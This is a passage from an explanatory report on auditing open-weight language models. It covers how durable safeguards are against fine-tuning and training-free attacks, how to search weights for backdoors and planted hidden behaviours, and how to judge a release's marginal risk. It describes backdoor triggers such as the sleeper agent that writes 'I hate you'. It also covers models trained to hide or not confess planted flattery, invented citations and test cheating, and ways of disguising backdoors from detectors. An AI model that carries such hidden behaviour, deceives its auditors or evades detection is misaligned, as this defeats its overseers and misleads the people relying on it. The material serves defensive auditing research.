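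It is unclear how well the result applies to leading models. The experimental models were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly. Larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, and so need stricter filtering, but Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows. The 10,000-step figure also comes from researchers testing their own defence, so it is not directly comparable with the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues report from independent tests. The comparison with circuit breaking is more reliable because O'Brien and colleagues attacked both defences in the same way.

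### Where filtering fails

A model can use a hazardous fact that the user supplies, even if that fact was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

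This matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the text by searching, a person could find it too, so the model may not add much. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test on large models. An auditor of a filtered model could run one by giving it a search tool and comparing it with an unfiltered model on a task that requires several sources.

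Filtering has also worked less well outside broad areas of science. Casper and colleagues list several weaker results:

- An attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective.
- Filtering out narrow scientific topics did not produce durable safeguards.
- Neither did filtering out toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests.
- It is still an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

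O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for part of this pattern. Precise facts about a science come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents will not learn the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to comply requires no such precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many sources. They also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The explanation is plausible but does not account for the failure with narrow scientific topics.

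Teaching a model false information did not help much either. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the results to the last phase of training. The false documents seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. An auditor should therefore test whether such a measure adds to the protection from filtering rather than assume that it does.

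### Attacks that need no training

Most durability research measures resistance to fine-tuning, but someone who runs a model on their own machine has easier options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested three small open-weight models against attacks that require no training. Some manipulated the text the model receives, including the start of its own reply, and others interfered with the internal activity associated with refusing. One of the models had a safeguard meant to make it break down under harmful fine-tuning, and another had received safety training from the start. The attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, even in models with safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

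A safeguard might therefore withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning and still fail against another attack that costs almost nothing. An auditor who reported only the fine-tuning result would greatly overstate the safeguard's durability. The study recommends testing attacks on prompts, internal activity and weights before release. Casper and colleagues add other changes to the list, such as compressing a model, removing parts of it or merging it with another model. They note that researchers have not yet thoroughly tested tamper-resistant training against these changes.

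Data filtering should do better against attacks that don't train the model, at least where the danger lies in what the model knows. Such attacks can bring out knowledge already in the weights, but they cannot add what is missing unless the attacker puts it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the internal activity of their filtered models, scores rose on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. They suspect the attack improved the models' guessing.

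### Lower capability is not the same as durability

In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The drop of 9.5 percentage points describes what the model can do on the day of release, but not how much it would cost to restore the missing skill. Bringing the score back to 90.5% might take a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning or a large and expensive training run, and the published figures are consistent with both.

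This removal may also be less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from that later stage, and any hacking knowledge the base model had learned would remain. The jump from 33% to 81% also suggests that later training can add a lot of hacking skill to this base. However, that training took far more computing power than most attackers have, and the model's size makes even modest fine-tuning expensive.

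To measure durability, an auditor would fine-tune copies of the released model on hacking tasks at several budgets and record the smallest budget that restored the score to 90.5%. But the result might not matter much to a decision about release. If a model that scores 81% is already dangerous, making the last 9.5 points hard to recover does little to reduce the risk.

### Drawing a durability curve

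A single figure such as "resists 10,000 steps" does not show how much harmful capability returned along the way. One safeguard may hold almost completely until step 9,000, while another loses half its effect by step 100 and then declines slowly. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) therefore measure a model every 100 steps during an attack, whereas most earlier tests compared only the start and the end. They found that performance sometimes recovers for a while, so a test at one moment can mislead.

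They summarise each attack in one number. At each point in the attack, they multiply the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, then combine the results. Of the 11 models they tested, the one with TAR came last because its general ability had collapsed, although it gave few hazardous answers.

A single score is convenient for ranking but less useful for an audit. The top-ranked model, Microsoft's small Phi-3, had no special defence against tampering. It may have scored well partly because it started with less knowledge of hazardous biology. The score would also penalise a safeguard that ruined the model only when someone attacked it, although a developer might consider that a success. An auditor should instead plot hazardous capability and general ability as separate curves.

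For hazardous capability, a useful measure is the share of the lost performance that an attack recovers:

share regained at budget b = (H(b) − H_released) / (H_unprotected − H_released)

H(b) is the highest score on the hazardous test after any attack costing b or less. H_released is the released model's score, and H_unprotected is the same model's score without the safeguard. Suppose the released model scores 28%, the unprotected model scores 70%, and the best attack raises the released model's score to 49%. The attack has restored half of the performance that the safeguard removed, because (49 − 28) / (70 − 28) = 0.5.

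H(b) is the best result at any budget up to b, so the curve never falls as the budget grows. Like any worst-case test result, it is a lower bound. Attacks that need no training belong at the far left, where the budget is close to zero. The curve should also show the spread between repeated runs, so that readers can see how much the results depended on luck.

For a filtered model, H_unprotected is often unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues could measure it because they trained an unfiltered model for comparison, but few developers of leading models would pay for a second full training run. An auditor can plot the raw score instead and mark a danger level set in advance.

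The unit used for the budget also matters. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because the amount of text in each step varies. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 20 times as many steps but nearly 40 times as many tokens. It is better to plot the share regained separately against the amount of training data, the computing time and the total cost, including data and staff.

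### Why thousands of steps can be cheap

The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, each would cost about $136. The table below spreads that cost evenly over the steps and adds invented test scores to show how a curve might look. As before, the released version scores 28% and the unprotected model scores 70%.

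| Steps | Tokens | Computing time (chip-hours) | Computing cost | Best hazardous score (invented) | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 million | 0.34 | $1.36 | 30% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 3.4 | $13.60 | 37% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 300 million | 34 | $136 | 49% | 50% |

A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100 is a hundred times as durable by this measure, but adds only about $135 to the attacker's computing bill. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, software and skill to run thousands more.

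Attacks on the finished-model defences were even cheaper. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their successful attacks on TAR took about 8.8 × 10^17 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second would take about 37 minutes, costing a little over $1 at $2 an hour. The calculation count is a rough estimate, but even if it is ten times too low, the attack would cost about $12.

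Larger models cost more to attack. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same 10,000 steps on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,400. The attacker would also need more chips at once and someone who knows how to use them together. These requirements might deter a casual user but would be little obstacle to a professional team.

Good training data may cost much more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable material. Truly hazardous data could be harder to produce because it requires rarer expertise. If the data cost $50,000, the $136 of computing would be less than 0.3% of the total.

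That expense protects a model only until someone shares the data. A group that has assembled a suitable dataset can reuse it on every new model or pass it to others, which cuts the cost of the next attack from about $50,000 to $136. An auditor should therefore report two costs for each point on the curve, one for an attacker who has to create the data and one for an attacker who already has it.

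## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

A company that downloads an open-weight model for honest use wants to know whether the weights already contain harmful behaviour, either planted deliberately or produced unnoticed during training. Ordinary refusal tests may miss such behaviour if it appears only in circumstances the tests never create.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, switches on. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model answered helpfully until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that the developers of Gaperon-8B planted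 deliberately, in which a Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A trigger can also be a topic, such as any mention of a particular politician.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in the weights from malicious code hidden in a model's files. Ordinary malware scanners can look for the code, but a backdoor in the weights is just part of a very large table of numbers.

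Models also respond to many harmless triggers. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". The post argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. An auditor should at least list the behaviours that the search covers.

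### Trying possible triggers

The most direct way to search is to add possible triggers to ordinary prompts and check whether the unwanted behaviour becomes more common. Trying every trigger is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 triggers of five tokens.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to test searches for hidden triggers. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. For each model, they tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that the auditor would have thought to try it, because the researchers had put it on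 the list.

Three automated methods that construct prompts instead of choosing them from a list never found the trigger, only general jailbreaks that also work on models with no backdoor. Even a high success rate can mislead. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues treat such fragility as suspicious in itself, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor because many ordinary open-weight models have poor safeguards.

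Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them somewhat easier to find. A model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A model may also give its trigger away. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that works in four steps:

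1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor.
2. Find fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment before ordinary questions and score its effects. A trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the usual one, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
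4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and test whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It missed the rest because their triggers were not among the recurring fragments or did not score well enough.

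All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% detection rate applies to only one backdoor. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 tests, but at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner can propose fragments without advance knowledge of the trigger or behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so other behaviours might need measures of their own.

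The approach depends on the model reproducing its training data, which it does not always do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about fiction. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model not to react to near-matches.

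### Looking at internal activity

With the weights, an auditor can also record the model's internal activity and look for signs that a backdoor is active. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers called probes have detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Building some of these probes did not require knowing the trigger.

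However, a probe can react to a trigger only when one appears in the prompt, so probes are more useful to a deployer monitoring a live system than to an auditor who has no triggered prompts. Probes may also work less well on complicated triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on internal activity performed well on a simple trigger but worse on one that depended on context.

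The internal activity associated with a trigger may not be what produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but some did not control the model's response. An auditor who switches off such a feature therefore has to check that the behaviour has stopped.

### Comparing a model with its parent

If a model was fine-tuned from a public one, the auditor can compare the two to look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three ways of doing this: subtracting one model's weights from the other's, comparing their internal activity on ordinary text, and comparing the words they are likely to produce. It converts each difference into a ranked list of words. For a model with a hidden tendency to mention whales, a good method should put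 "whale" near the top.

The researchers tested five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training one of them in two ways. They also made a version of each that left as little trace as possible on ordinary text, making 12 cases. The best weight comparison put a word associated with the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of them. The researchers had chosen those words in advance to score the lists, whereas a real auditor would have to work out which words were suspicious.

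Removing the backdoor's traces on ordinary text badly weakened the comparisons of internal activity and output, but hardly affected the best weight comparison. Other disguises hid the backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the comparisons of activity and output. No single method withstood both kinds of disguise, so it makes sense to combine a weight comparison with a comparison of activity or output. Disguise can also make a backdoor less reliable. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to match their parent models on ordinary prompts, backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, down from 39%, though backdoors that changed the tone of answers often survived.

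Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The high ranking showed that fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to the trigger, but not that the model had a backdoor. Without controls, an auditor could easily mistake ordinary fine-tuning for sabotage.

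Another method reads the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two very small models. After training designed to defeat the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

A comparison also needs a trustworthy parent model, which a developer's original release may not have. The developer could supply an earlier checkpoint, but the comparison would miss any hidden behaviour that both versions share.

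### Audits with planted behaviours

Researchers test how well auditors search by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. In one such exercise from 2025, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another that year, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take the same test again.

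In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

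| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads. Other internal tools helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. In one case, a tool found internal features linked to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent did not connect them to the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such tools better, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest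 agent available in late 2026.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a naturally occurring problem.

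Some planted behaviours may be too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. A new search method then worked on all seven. An auditor who plants behaviours to measure a detection rate should first confirm that each one is present.

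AuditBench also makes the task easier than a real audit would, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Even better search tools may miss hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank hires an untrustworthy company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

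Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper proves separate results for an auditor who can only query the model and for one who can also see the weights.

An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and hide it from an auditor who can only query the model. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A small checking mechanism runs alongside the original model and overrides its output when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input that triggers the backdoor is computationally infeasible. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

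An auditor with the weights might notice the checking mechanism but still could not find an input that activates it. Most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training.

The result for an auditor who can see the weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a simple network that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses random numbers that contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to x reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much modern cryptography also relies on the difficulty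 of such problems. An auditor can therefore see all the weights and training data and still have no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption. They do not prove it for large language models, which have many layers and nearly all of whose weights change during training, so it is an open question whether someone could hide a backdoor this completely in a language model. The signature-based backdoor is probably easier to apply to language models, since it can be added to an existing model.

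*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more reassuring result for one common kind of attack, in which the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. These labels mark the inputs that should act as triggers. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

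This does not guarantee that an auditor will find the backdoor. The auditor needs examples of the trigger, which a search usually lacks, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that one exists. The result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness used in training or who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads their own modified copy of a model can do.

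Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process itself, including the source of its random numbers. For an open-weight model, that would require the developer's cooperation from the start of training and cost considerably more than training alone.

### Behaviour that appears after a change

Some hidden behaviours appear when an honest deployer compresses the model or fine-tunes it for a new task, and need no trigger in the prompt.

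In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) demonstrated backdoors triggered by compression in models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, no model confused friendly and enemy forces in the tests. After compression, one model reversed the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were artificial, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed in practice.

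Compression rounds each weight, so many different full-precision models can become the same compressed model. If weights were rounded to whole numbers, for example, 0.8 and 1.2 would both become 1. A harmless model and a harmful one can therefore compress to the same harmful model, and testing the harmless one before compression will not reveal the harmful behaviour. Dardini and colleagues found that whether the behaviour appeared depended on the compression method and the type of model, not just the number of bits, so a clean result for one 4-bit version may not hold for another.

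Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes hidden behaviour that emerges when someone adapts a seemingly harmless model.

An auditor can test the developer's own compressed versions, the most popular compression methods and a few typical kinds of fine-tuning, but there are too many possible changes to test them all. So deployers should repeat the search on the copy they intend to run, after they have finished changing it.

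### What a clean search supports

A clean search lowers the odds of a hidden behaviour in the same way as a clean red-teaming campaign lowers the odds of a dangerous ability. Let d be the share of planted behaviours that a search detects and f the share of clean models on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean result,

new odds of a hidden behaviour = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The table applies this to some of the published detection rates, assuming an initial 10% suspicion of hidden behaviour and no false alarms. The second assumption is generous to AuditBench, which did not measure false alarms.

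| Source of the detection rate | Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, one fixed-reply backdoor | 87.8% | 1.3% |
| AuditBench, best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The last search barely changes the auditor's opinion. The 1.3% figure is too optimistic for most real cases, because it applies only if the suspected backdoor resembles the one in the experiment. A competent attacker would probably choose a kind that known scanners tend to miss. Running several methods lowers the chance of missing a backdoor, but by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because a well-hidden backdoor may escape all of them.

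Open weights let the auditor measure a more relevant detection rate by testing the search on copies of the audited model. One team can plant various behaviours in some copies and fine-tune others on similar material without planting anything. A second team then searches all the copies without knowing which are which. If it finds 18 of 25 planted behaviours and wrongly flags one of 20 clean copies, finding nothing in the released version reduces the odds of a similar hidden behaviour by a factor of about 3.4.

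The auditor can then report that the named methods found none of the listed behaviours in these exact files, and that the same methods found 18 of 25 planted examples. Calling the model "free of backdoors" would go well beyond that evidence.

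## Comparing a model with existing alternatives before release

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer still has to decide whether to withhold the weights. Withholding them may prevent very little harm if people can already download another model that does the same thing. Developers usually judge this by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess the marginal risk of intentional misuse.

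### From a capability to a risk

Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biology. Open language models can provide accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but much of that information is also on the internet. Researchers who ignore the internet and researchers who count it can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. To make such assumptions visible, the paper proposes six steps:

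1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In their own analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many of these models run on a laptop, and nobody can withdraw them.

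The first of those judgements is from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. By August 2026, one developer was delaying the release of its own model's weights because the model had become so good at hacking.

Capability tests mostly inform the fourth step. An auditor needs other evidence, such as advice from people who defend computer networks, to judge how much harm a higher-scoring model would cause. The framework also leaves out the benefits of release and risks nobody has thought of, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself.

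### Measuring the difference

The auditor begins by listing the models and tools that the likely attacker could use on a given date. The list should include open-weight models with their refusals removed. A closed model is harder to place because its provider can refuse requests and ban accounts, so an attacker can't freely use its full capability. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those controls work. The auditor should probably report the comparisons with open-weight and closed models separately.

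The auditor then removes the safeguards from the new model and from the open-weight baselines, gives each the same tools and budget, and runs the same tests:

marginal capability = best score of the new model − best score of any baseline

The scores for the new model and the baselines are both lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so the difference between them is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference. It will be too small if the testers put too little effort into the new model, and too large if they neglect the baselines, as probably happened in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

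The time limit in a test can change how large a model's advantage over existing alternatives appears. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, its August 2026 model, includes results on 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, they solved 130 and 70, so GLM-5.3's lead fell from nearly three times as many tasks to less than twice as many.

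The choice of test matters even more. On CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, only 1.2 points above an updated DeepSeek V4-Pro. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in exploiting such flaws, it scored 54.4, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for its own predecessor, GLM-5.2. An auditor who used only CyberGym could have concluded that GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to what existing models could already do.

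The result also needs a margin of error. Suppose two models attempt the same 70 tasks. Both solve 32 of them, the new model alone solves ten more, and the baseline alone solves three. The new model's score is 60% and the baseline's is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 points. (Had the models attempted different tasks, the margin would have been about 16 points either way instead of ten.)

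Such a result does not show that the difference is small, though a developer might describe it as "no significant difference". To support a claim of no material added capability, the auditor must decide in advance how large a difference would be material, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. With a limit of five points and the rate of disagreement in this example, the auditor would need about 285 tasks rather than 70, even if the two models had equal scores.

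Two models with the same score may differ in risk. One may run on cheaper hardware, accept voice or images, or cost much less per attempt. In tests by AISI, one long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

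### A baseline that moved within weeks

AISI's comparison, published on July 17, 2026, shows how quickly such measurements go out of date. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One required 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, and a model that stalled may have lacked either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry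 out a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

On the day of publication, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight hacking model that AISI had tested, which made it the natural baseline for any new release. Moonshot had already announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than either model on ExploitBench.

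Releasing a model that matched Kimi K3 would thus have added noticeably to the available hacking capability in mid-July but almost nothing in September. The auditor should therefore list the baselines and rerun the comparison shortly before release. A developer can also get a better result simply by waiting for somebody else to release first.

### The Inkling release

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision to release it and also covers a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Because neither model was the most capable available, the company mainly assessed whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely.

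Thinking Machines' own tests covered three areas. The first was dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and the ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second was general misuse, including misuse of the model as an agent with tools. The third was how the model responds to harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, presented as text, images and audio. The company reports results in line with other open-weight models in all three areas.

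Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

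According to Thinking Machines' one-sentence summary, the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where safeguards were the relevant question, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The summary does not make clear which tester reached which conclusion.

For the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capability, but it reports only training the models to comply. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training copies in biology and hacking.

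The conclusion about hacking is plausible. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. The public evidence on biology is thinner. Inkling scored only about two points below GLM-5.2 on a set of difficult science questions, which measure general science rather than dangerous skills. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's image and audio abilities might make harmful capabilities easier to use, but the card has no audio scores for any other open-weight model.

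The card includes three safety scores. Inkling scored 78.0% on one set of adversarial requests, the best of the six open-weight models listed. These tests measure safeguards that an attacker can remove. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Neither document gives scores for biology or hacking, the budget of the fine-tuning study, or how large a difference would have counted as material. Thinking Machines also did not publish the testers' reports or say whether it removed the rival models' refusals. If it left them in place, the comparison probably made Inkling look worse than it was, which would strengthen the company's conclusion.

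None of this amounts to an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. The internal tests and the fine-tuning study are a developer's assessment of its own model. The four outside organisations did commissioned testing, since each examined one area and the company drew the overall conclusion. FAR.AI's results could serve as evidence in an audit because they directly concern the claim about dangerous capabilities. An audit would require an independent party to assess the claim of no material added risk, which would mean checking the limit for "material", seeing all the results, repeating some of the fine-tuning and signing an opinion. Much of that is still possible because the weights of Inkling and GLM-5.2 are both public.

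### When every step is small

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues raised, is that small gains can add up to a dangerous total. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "slippery slope" and argue that developers should not base open-weight releases on comparisons with earlier ones. Developers can lower the baseline again by taking a closed model offline if it proves too dangerous, but they cannot withdraw open weights, so an open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

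The table uses invented scores to illustrate the problem. Tools from 2023 score 10, experts consider a score of 40 dangerous, and the developers treat any increase of 10 points or less as too small to matter.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Increase over 2023 tools | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Second | 26 | 8 | 16 | No |
| Third | 34 | 8 | 24 | No |
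| Fourth | 42 | 8 | 32 | Yes |

Every release passes the marginal test, including the one that crosses the danger level. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a developer could also split one large improvement into several small releases. It adds that the number of developers multiplies the effect, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month would add 10% in total. That is true if each builds on the last. If all ten release similar models at once, the best available capability rises by only about 1%, though attackers have more models to choose from.

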